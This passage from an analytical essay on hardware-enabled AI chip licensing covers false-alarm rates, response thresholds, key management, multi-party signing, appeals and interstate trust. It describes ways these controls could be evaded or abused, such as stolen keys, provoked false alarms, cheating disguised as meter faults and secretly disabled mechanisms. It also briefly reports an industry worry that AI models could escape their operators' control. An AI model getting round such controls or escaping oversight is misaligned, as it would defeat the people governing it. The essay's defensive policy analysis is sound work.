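| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | Several interruptions an hour | Tens of seconds lost each time |
| Meta, full restart | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 10 minutes lost; 44% productive |
| Meta, partial restart | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes lost; 80% productive |

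The first row comes from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster in which five organisations shared the monitoring. The Google figures are from the company's *Gemini 2.5* technical report (2025).

Meta's partial restart divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This would also greatly reduce the training time lost to false alarms. With full restarts of 10 minutes, 27 extra stops a day would cut Meta's productive time from 44% to about 26%. With partial restarts of 3 minutes, the same stops would take up less than 6% of the day. Salpekar and colleagues measured the recovery time on 98,000 GPUs, but tested the effect on the model's accuracy on only 256.

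A 1,000-GPU job at ByteDance, the same size as the leased cluster, had to start 28 times in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code. A hundred false alarms a year would add fewer than three stops every ten days. An operator might hardly notice the extra stops if each needed only a restart, but would certainly notice losing a chip each time.

### Most alarms will be false

Silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates the wrong result without reporting an error, is a hardware fault that is especially easy to confuse with cheating. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates, from experience at Google, that about one chip in 1,000 has this fault. The leased cluster would have about one such chip, and a cluster of 100,000 would have about 100.

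In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of faulty devices. When the team repeated the exact work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs made the mistake every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the chip entered service.

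An auditor who finds a wrong hash therefore can't rule out a hardware fault by running a standard test, or even by repeating the job successfully. This makes the attribution problem harder. At Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, but tracing each cause took engineers several hours to several days. Deterministic training, which makes repeated runs give identical results, would help. At ByteDance, it changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%.

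Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real events are rare. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector of silent corruption on two small language models. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps and caught 71% of the deliberately introduced faults on one model and 63% on the other. At that false-alarm rate, a training run with Meta's 20-second steps would have about 2.7 false alarms a day. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated one real corruption every week or two during Gemini training. If all these figures applied to the same cluster, only about 2–4% of the alarms would be real.

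People who forget this and treat almost every alarm as real commit the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

For licence violations, nobody yet knows the base rate. As an illustration, suppose that 100,000 chips produce 10,000 false alarms and 100 real breaches a year, and that the check catches 90 of the breaches. The chance that an alarm is real is

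90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

A second check can raise this figure greatly. Suppose it confirms 90% of real breaches but only 1% of false alarms. That leaves 81 breaches and 100 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real is now 45%. A third check of the same quality leaves about 73 breaches and one false alarm, which raises the chance to almost 99%. But this works only if the checks fail independently. If all three use the same faulty clock, they may all give the same wrong result.

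### A threshold for acting

The licensor can compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a signal comes from a real breach, H the harm that a response would avert, and C the cost of the response if there was no breach. The response is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

pH > (1 − p)C.

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > C ÷ (C + H).

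Take a stall that costs a cluster of 100,000 chips 15 minutes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, C is $50,000. If a stall during a real breach averts $1 million of harm, the threshold is

50,000 ÷ (50,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 5%.

Suppose erasure would prevent $5 million of harm if the violation were real, but would cost $5 million if the alarm were false, perhaps because it destroyed unsaved work. Erasure would then be worthwhile on average only if the probability of a real violation were above 50%. These amounts are illustrative.

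In the example with three checks, the first alarm (0.9%) would justify only a log entry and an alert. The second (45%) would justify a stall, and the third (99%) would justify erasure. When a stall and erasure both pass their thresholds, the licensor should choose the one with the larger value of pH − (1 − p)C. With these figures, erasure is better than doing nothing when p is above 50%, but better than a stall only when p is above about 55%.

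While training Gemini 2.5, Google responded to weak evidence with a check that took little compute. The software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the outputs of individual chips. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and only 6% of those involved real corruption. By the formula, this was worthwhile if catching a corruption saved at least 16 times as much time as repeating a step took. It almost certainly did, since finding a faulty machine had previously taken many hours.

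ByteDance also begins with less disruptive measures. Its software removes a machine at once if a disk or GPU has clearly failed, but usually waits for two network alerts within five minutes before doing so, because many network faults clear up by themselves. If diagnostic tests find nothing, it restarts the job. Trying again resolved about 23% of failures in 19 large training jobs. A licence check could similarly run twice before it triggered a stall.

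A tamper response may have only milliseconds to act, which is too little time to check whether an alarm is real. The designer therefore has to make false alarms extremely rare or make erasure cheaper to undo. If a chip serves a model whose weights are safely stored elsewhere, an unnecessary wipe might cost $5,000 instead of $5 million. With the same $5 million of harm at stake, the threshold for wiping falls from 50% to 0.1%. Backups don't reduce the cost of permanent disablement in the same way, because the chip itself is lost.

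### Where the formula fails

The formula is least helpful when the possible harm is catastrophic. If H is $1 trillion, a response that costs $5 million is justified when p is only one in 200,000. Nobody could estimate p that precisely, so the licensor would end up responding to every signal. Accepting that is a political decision, which the licensor should make openly instead of hiding it in a very large value of H.

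Even for smaller harms, p will be uncertain until licences have been in use for some time. If the licensor thinks p is between 1% and 20%, a stall with a threshold of 5% may or may not be justified. It then makes sense to start with a reversible response and gather evidence in the meantime. A trial period without enforcement would also help establish the false-alarm rate.

Adversaries will adapt to a known threshold. An operator who learns that the licensor ignores isolated meter faults could cheat only in ways that look like one. The licensor could therefore investigate a random sample of weak signals, say one in 20. An adversary might also cause false alarms deliberately, which would make the past false-alarm rate a poor guide to the future rate.

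C also changes when many chips fail together. A bad firmware update might trigger 600 alarms in an hour, and assessing each one separately would miss that a whole service had gone down. The formula also assumes that the same party bears both costs. In the leased cluster, the operator bears the cost of an unnecessary stall while the developer benefits from a necessary one, so a licensor that bears neither cost could easily set the threshold too low.

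### What it takes to keep work running

Several measures would reduce the cost of a false alarm, but most of them also give a guilty operator more time. Using the example licence, which lasts 6.8 days:

| Measure | What it protects against | Price in delayed enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stored spare licences | Late renewals and restarts | Up to 6.8 days for each spare |
| Validity of several days | Short network failures | Up to the whole period of validity |
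| Grace period after expiry | Renewals that arrive slightly late | The length of the grace period |
| Backup channels | Long network failures | None directly, but licences must last until the backup works |
| Spare chips | A broken or suspended chip | A forbidden job can continue on the spares |
| Regular checkpoints | Lost progress after a halt | A forbidden job also loses little and can resume elsewhere |

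With one spare licence and a three-day grace period, these delays could let a chip run for 16.6 days after the licensor decided to stop renewing its licence. The Llama 3 interruption record covers 54 days, so the licensor could still stop a training run of that length well before it finished. But even a one-day delay is far too long if someone is stealing the weights, so grace periods should apply to expired licences but not to signs of tampering.

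Spare licences are especially useful for training, because a single missing renewal can stop the job. If a job uses 1,000 leased chips and one renewal in 1,000 fails to arrive, there is a 63% chance that at least one chip will lack a licence in any given round. Spares on each chip would prevent most of these stops, but Petrie warns that operators could stockpile them. To guard against this, the chip could provide signed evidence that it had used its old licences before the regulator issued new ones.

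In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, so every reboot uses up a spare licence. Keeping the allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but an outsider cannot. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests carrying requests and licences on physical storage devices, as a last resort, if the network fails for longer than the licences last.

Spare chips need licences before an emergency. At Lablup, nobody renewed the GPU licences after technicians replaced some hardware, so the affected machines could not rejoin the cluster. The job needed 60 machines, and automatic restarts kept failing for hours. The operators fixed this by switching to floating licences, which machines can draw from a shared pool. That would be risky for export control because a smuggled chip might draw from the pool too. Licensing named spares in advance would be safer.

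Replacements are common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many repairs requiring the vendor. ByteDance uses past failures to estimate how many standby machines will be enough 99% of the time. If the leased cluster had 125 servers, each with a 5% chance of failing in a month, two spares would be enough on 99% of days, provided the operator replaced any used spares daily. With 100 false alarms a year as well, the cluster would need three.

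Spares also allow the operator to investigate without stopping the job. When one of ByteDance's training jobs hung, the software removed six suspect machines and restarted the job on standbys. Several days of testing showed that only two of the six were defective. A licensor could treat a faulty meter the same way, by holding the suspect chip for examination while a spare took its place. This would be wrong if the job itself was forbidden.

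**Checkpoints.** A common formula for the best interval between checkpoints is

T = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

On Lablup's cluster, saving took about 18 seconds in the first phase of training and failures came every 56.2 hours, so the best interval between saves, T, was about 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 2.2 hours in that phase. Over the whole period they lost an average of 59 minutes of work per failure, and reloading took another 33 minutes. If false alarms doubled the number of stops, T would fall to about 32 minutes.

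ByteDance can save its training progress at every step, with an overhead below 0.9%, by keeping copies in the memory and on the local disks of its own servers. With saves this frequent, a false alarm that interrupts training loses much less progress.

### Training runs and live services

Halting a training run that has a recent checkpoint mainly leaves chips idle and delays the finishing date. But users of a live service may need an answer immediately, and restarting the service an hour later does not help them. If a hospital uses the service to check prescriptions, for example, a false alarm could do far more harm than the loss of computing time.

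Live services tolerate the loss of a single machine better, and they benefit from a warning before the hardware stops. *SpotServe* (2023) describes a system for serving language models on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. The system uses the notice period to move unfinished work to other machines.

If a machine disappears too early, the system abandons the cached context but keeps running with the weights on the remaining machines. If every copy of some part of the model is lost, it has to reload the weights from storage. A licensor could similarly give an expired chip 10 minutes to finish its current conversations while accepting no new ones. But if all the chips expired at once, there would be nowhere to move the work.

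The two kinds of work therefore need different renewal schedules. A live service should spread out its licences' expiry dates. If the leased chips' licences expired evenly over 6.8 days and the chips had no spares, a one-day failure of the renewal system would stop about 15% of them, and the rest could keep serving customers. The same schedule would be bad for training, because the first licence to expire would stop the whole job. A training cluster should renew all its licences together, well before they expire and just after saving a checkpoint.

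## Who controls the response, and how could it be misused?

Someone could also stop an honest operator's chips on purpose. The party whose signature keeps a chip running can withhold that signature for reasons unrelated to any violation, and anyone who steals or destroys the signing key gains some of the same power.

### How someone could abuse the power

A thief who copies the licensor's private key can issue unlimited licences that every chip accepts. The licensor may not notice for some time, because the forged licences pass every check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design that fixes the matching public key in the circuit during manufacture, so replacing the key could be impossible. This stops anyone from substituting a different licensor later, but the chips would go on accepting licences forged with a stolen key.

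An attacker could stop the chips without going near a data centre by destroying the key used to make licences. Nobody could then make new ones, and under the example licence every chip without spare licences would stop within 6.8 days. If no copy of the key survived, the chips would never work again.

A rival could also provoke a false violation. Disrupting the network can make location checks fail, and an insider who disturbs one chip can delay a training run on thousands of others. False violations are especially dangerous when the response is irreversible, because anyone who can provoke one can destroy the chip. Signals that an outsider can cause remotely should therefore never be enough to trigger erasure or disablement.

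A government acting as licensor could misuse its control without attacking anything, by refusing to renew the leased cluster's licences until the host country gave way in an unrelated trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, give the example of states that jointly control the rules and use them to throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one other state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. They also warn that a state which had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could increase its lead by refusing to sign updates for everyone else's.

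### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market, could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking. It also said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

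The technology is mature, but that is not evidence that the H20 contains a switch. Petrie inferred in 2024 that the related H100 already had the security features that licensing needs, but somebody would still have to write and install the firmware. That may not reassure a foreign buyer much, since the manufacturer signs the firmware and could add a licence check in a later update.

The following week Nvidia published a fuller answer in English and Chinese, and urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system,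 and that a kill switch creates such a weakness. He notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. Reber accepts features like "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them, but he compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. It was about to resume sales of the H20, and had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if those sales had not stopped. But Reber's point about a single weakness is good, especially against a licence that depends on one signing key. His objection to secret controls does not apply to a licence the buyer knows about, although his parking-brake comparison still applies.

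Since then Nvidia has accepted more tracking. For example, it plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud providers. In November 2026 it also signalled that it was open to government limits on chip exports to US adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes as a notable shift. On 3 December chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", whatever the outcome (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). None of this amounts to support for a kill switch, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip and Nvidia can obey a law without endorsing it.

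CNAS argues that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. The operator would know about the licence, and the chip would stop when a renewal did not arrive. CNAS would use these mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, which would spare most of the equipment on Reber's list. It recommends that, before relying on the mechanisms against determined adversaries, the US government hire people to attack them and offer a public prize for finding flaws in current chips. CNAS sees an advantage in installing the mechanisms early and leaving them unused until a threat appears. A foreign buyer might see that as the main danger, because a later government could activate them for a different purpose.

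Aarne and Petrie answer the objection differently. They expect that a government would adopt a scheme like theirs only if it came to see some AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Such a government would impose some form of control anyway, and guarantee processors could make that control more private and less dependent on one country. This argument is persuasive for a treaty signed in an emergency, but weaker for everyday export enforcement, where governments could rely on inspections instead.

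Some people want stronger powers to shut down AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, suggests hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically when they exceed a threshold. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for real-time kill switches in the systems that coordinate AI clusters, and for sensors in the chips to detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use. He said that current safety work assumes people can pull the plug, and that "the models are really devious" (The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*).

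Ho's proposal shows that at least one senior engineer at an AI company wants hardware that can stop a model, but not that AI companies would accept an outside licensor. Ho was worried about AI systems escaping their operators' control, so the operator would presumably hold the switch. Nvidia's complaint about disabling GPUs without the user's consent would then not apply, though an intruder who took over the switch could still stop the whole cluster.

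### How many signatures should a licence need?

Sharing the power to sign removes the single weakness that Reber describes. Under a k-of-n rule, a licence is valid if at least k of n parties sign it.

Suppose that each signer is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. With one signer, 1% of renewals fail at the first attempt. If all five of five signers are necessary, the failure rate rises to

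1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

If any three of the five are enough, a renewal fails only when at least three are unavailable at once:

(10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup>) + (5 × 0.01<sup>4</sup> × 0.99) + 0.01<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.001%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three absent signers out of five. If the leased cluster renewed all its licences together, 54 times a year, a rule requiring all five signers would fail at the first attempt two or three times a year, and a rule requiring any three would fail about once in 1,900 years. A failed attempt need not stop any chips if the signers can try again before the old licences expire. Real failure rates would be higher, because signers who use the same software or cloud provider could all go offline together.

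Requiring three of five signatures instead of all five gives up some protection against collusion. When all five must sign, one honest signer can block an improper licence, but when three are enough, three dishonest signers can issue one despite the other two. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands during the system's lifetime, and again that these events are independent. The chance that all five keys do so is about one in 3.2 million, while the chance that at least three do is about one in 860. If three of the signers are close allies, however, they may control the system from the first day.

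| Rule | Renewals that fail at the first attempt | Signers who could issue an improper licence | Signers who could block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| One of five | One in 10 billion | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | About 0.001% | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | About 0.1% | 4 | 2 |
| Five of five | 4.9% | 5 | 1 |

If issuing a licence takes k of n signers, blocking one takes n − k + 1, so the two numbers add up to n + 1. Making one abuse harder therefore makes the other easier unless more signers join. A five-of-nine scheme would require five colluders for either abuse, but there would be nine keys to guard.

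Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating licence. Chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, which is strong protection against political pressure. But one state could license smuggled chips by itself, and anyone who stole one state's key could license any chip. Export control therefore needs signatures from more than one state.

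Aarne and Petrie would require every major state or bloc to agree to any change in the rules that chips enforce. Each set of rules would expire after a few months, so every chip would lock if they failed to agree on a new version. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signers extend the old rules.

The number of signatures needed for an extension is a problem too. With three blocs and a majority rule, two could make demands of the third by threatening to let its chips expire. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old rules in some of its data centres. Its chips could attest to the version they were running, but the state might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. A possible remedy is to keep each signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting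 versions. Researchers have yet to work out the details.

### No secret lever

A quorum can still abuse its power if nobody else knows what it has signed. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) sets out requirements for a guarantee processor that both owners and governments could trust. The hardware may prevent certain computations, but only under policies that the authorities have disclosed, with no "secret lever" for shutting down a service. It must never help anyone spy on the owner, even after a firmware update.

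Dalrymple would also like the system to work when data can enter the building but not leave it. Satellites could broadcast signed rules and location signals, so the chips would not have to send anything out. Petrie's main embedded design would not work in such a building, because its chips have to send out nonces.

Disclosure should cover individual refusals as well as general rules. If the licensor had to sign and publish its reason for each refusal, the operator could at least challenge it. Some details, such as a customer's identity, would have to stay confidential, and Dalrymple accepts that policies may include confidential data used in safety tests.

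The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes making the mechanisms fully open source and auditable, which would let outsiders look for hidden controls. They may still miss a subtle weakness, since it can look like an ordinary design choice. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and recommend that designers from rival countries justify every choice to one another. The finished chips must also match the published design. To check this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends taking apart a random sample and photographing the circuits. If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of a few hundred would probably include one of them, but the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

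Some limits could bind the signers themselves. Dalrymple wants a quorum to be able to change its own membership, so that a system run by one country could later become international without new chips. He also wants updates that permanently rule out certain future restrictions. Aarne and Petrie consider such limits hard to express in code, for example a ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state. A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be simpler. But users could then refuse a security fix, and the authorities could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

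The "bill of rights" for computing would limit the signers too. In Aarne and Petrie's version, small clusters with slow connections could run any workload, and workloads the authorities had once approved could stay permitted forever. A hospital could keep using an approved model throughout a dispute, for example. They expect these protections to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### Looking after the keys

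*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the signing keys in certified security modules in different parts of the world. Backups make accidental loss much less likely, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. A k-of-n rule, which requires any k of the n keys to sign a licence, reduces the need for backups. If three of five keys are required, licences can still be signed after any two keys are lost, and a thief with two keys cannot sign one.

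Using a different key for each batch of chips limits the damage from a theft. If a million chips are divided into 20 batches of 50,000, a thief with one key can unlock only 5% of them. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that at least one of the 20 is stolen is about 18%, compared with 1% for a single key. The average number of chips unlocked is still 10,000 a year, but losing all million at once becomes far less likely. This benefit depends on the licensor storing the keys separately, because a thief could otherwise take all 20 at once.

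In threshold signing, the parties hold shares of one private key and use them together to produce a single ordinary signature, so each chip needs only one public key. If someone steals a share, the parties can replace all their shares without changing the public key, provided they do so before the thief has enough old shares to sign. This method would suit chips with a public key fixed in the circuit.

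None of these measures would help if someone broke the signature method, perhaps with a quantum computer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore suggests using several kinds of security block on each chip, some with quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no cryptography.

### Appeal and restoration

Petrie leaves open how the licensor decides whom to authorise, so an operator's right to appeal would have to come from the law or the lease. For the leased cluster, a workable procedure might be:

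1. The licensor announces that it will not renew, and gives a signed reason, when it issues the last licence.
2. The operator has 6.8 days to appeal to a panel that does not answer to the licensor.
3. If the panel needs longer, it can authorise short bridging licences, perhaps for one day at a time and only for approved workloads.
4. If the operator wins, the licensor restores any allowance it cancelled and pays for the lost time.
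5. If the operator loses, the chips stop when the current licence runs out.

The panel would need its own signing key for step 3, or the licensor could defeat an appeal by doing nothing. That key would also need protecting. Bridging licences, like grace periods, should be unavailable when someone may be stealing weights.

The speed of the response is the main obstacle to a fair hearing. Dalrymple wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. No operator could appeal in that time. A reasonable compromise would be to let an emergency order stall chips immediately but expire after a day or two unless a larger quorum confirmed it. Emergency orders should not allow erasure or permanent disablement, because a successful appeal could not undo them.

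### Can rival states trust the same chip?

All these safeguards work only if the chip follows the rules. Some AI verification researchers think rival states will never be able to confirm that it does, and should stop trying to build a processor they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding any circuits for an inspector to find. Three decades of work on monitoring nuclear treaties have not produced an accepted way to prove that a complex electronic system has no hidden weaknesses.

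Their alternative is for each side to use its own devices and compare the results. The network taps proposed by Cankaya and colleagues work this way, because the operator can check a tap's hashes with its own equipment. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple optical ones that they can examine.

Cross-checks of this kind can reveal a violation, but they cannot easily stop one. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that could do both. All data would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Requiring approval from only one bloc would prevent this, but it would let each bloc license whatever it liked. If both blocs could find a neutral third signer they trusted, licences could require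 two of three approvals, so that neither bloc could issue or block one alone.

Without automatic stopping, states would have to respond to a violation themselves, for example by abandoning the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think that this could make an agreement more stable. In their simple model, cheating does not pay if

U × (1 − c) × w < 1,

where U is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't. If U is 1.5 and w is 75%, the agreement holds as long as c is above about 11%. Now suppose that the chips enforce the rules automatically, and one side has secretly learned to disable the mechanism. The honest side's chips stay locked while the other side races ahead. If this raises w to 90%, c has to be above about 26%.

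The values are illustrative, and the model has only two players. Aarne and Petrie also make an exception for a scenario they did not consider very plausible in April 2025. If a few hours of forbidden computing could do catastrophic damage or give one side a decisive advantage, states would have no time to respond and automatic rules would be safer.

Mechanisms for stopping chips could still operate within each country even if governments and foreign inspectors did not trust the same hardware. A government could license domestic chips using hardware it trusted, while the inspectors relied on their own taps. If the inspectors found a violation, they could demand that the host government withdraw the licences or cut the power. The host could refuse, but the inspectors would know because they could check whether the traffic had stopped.
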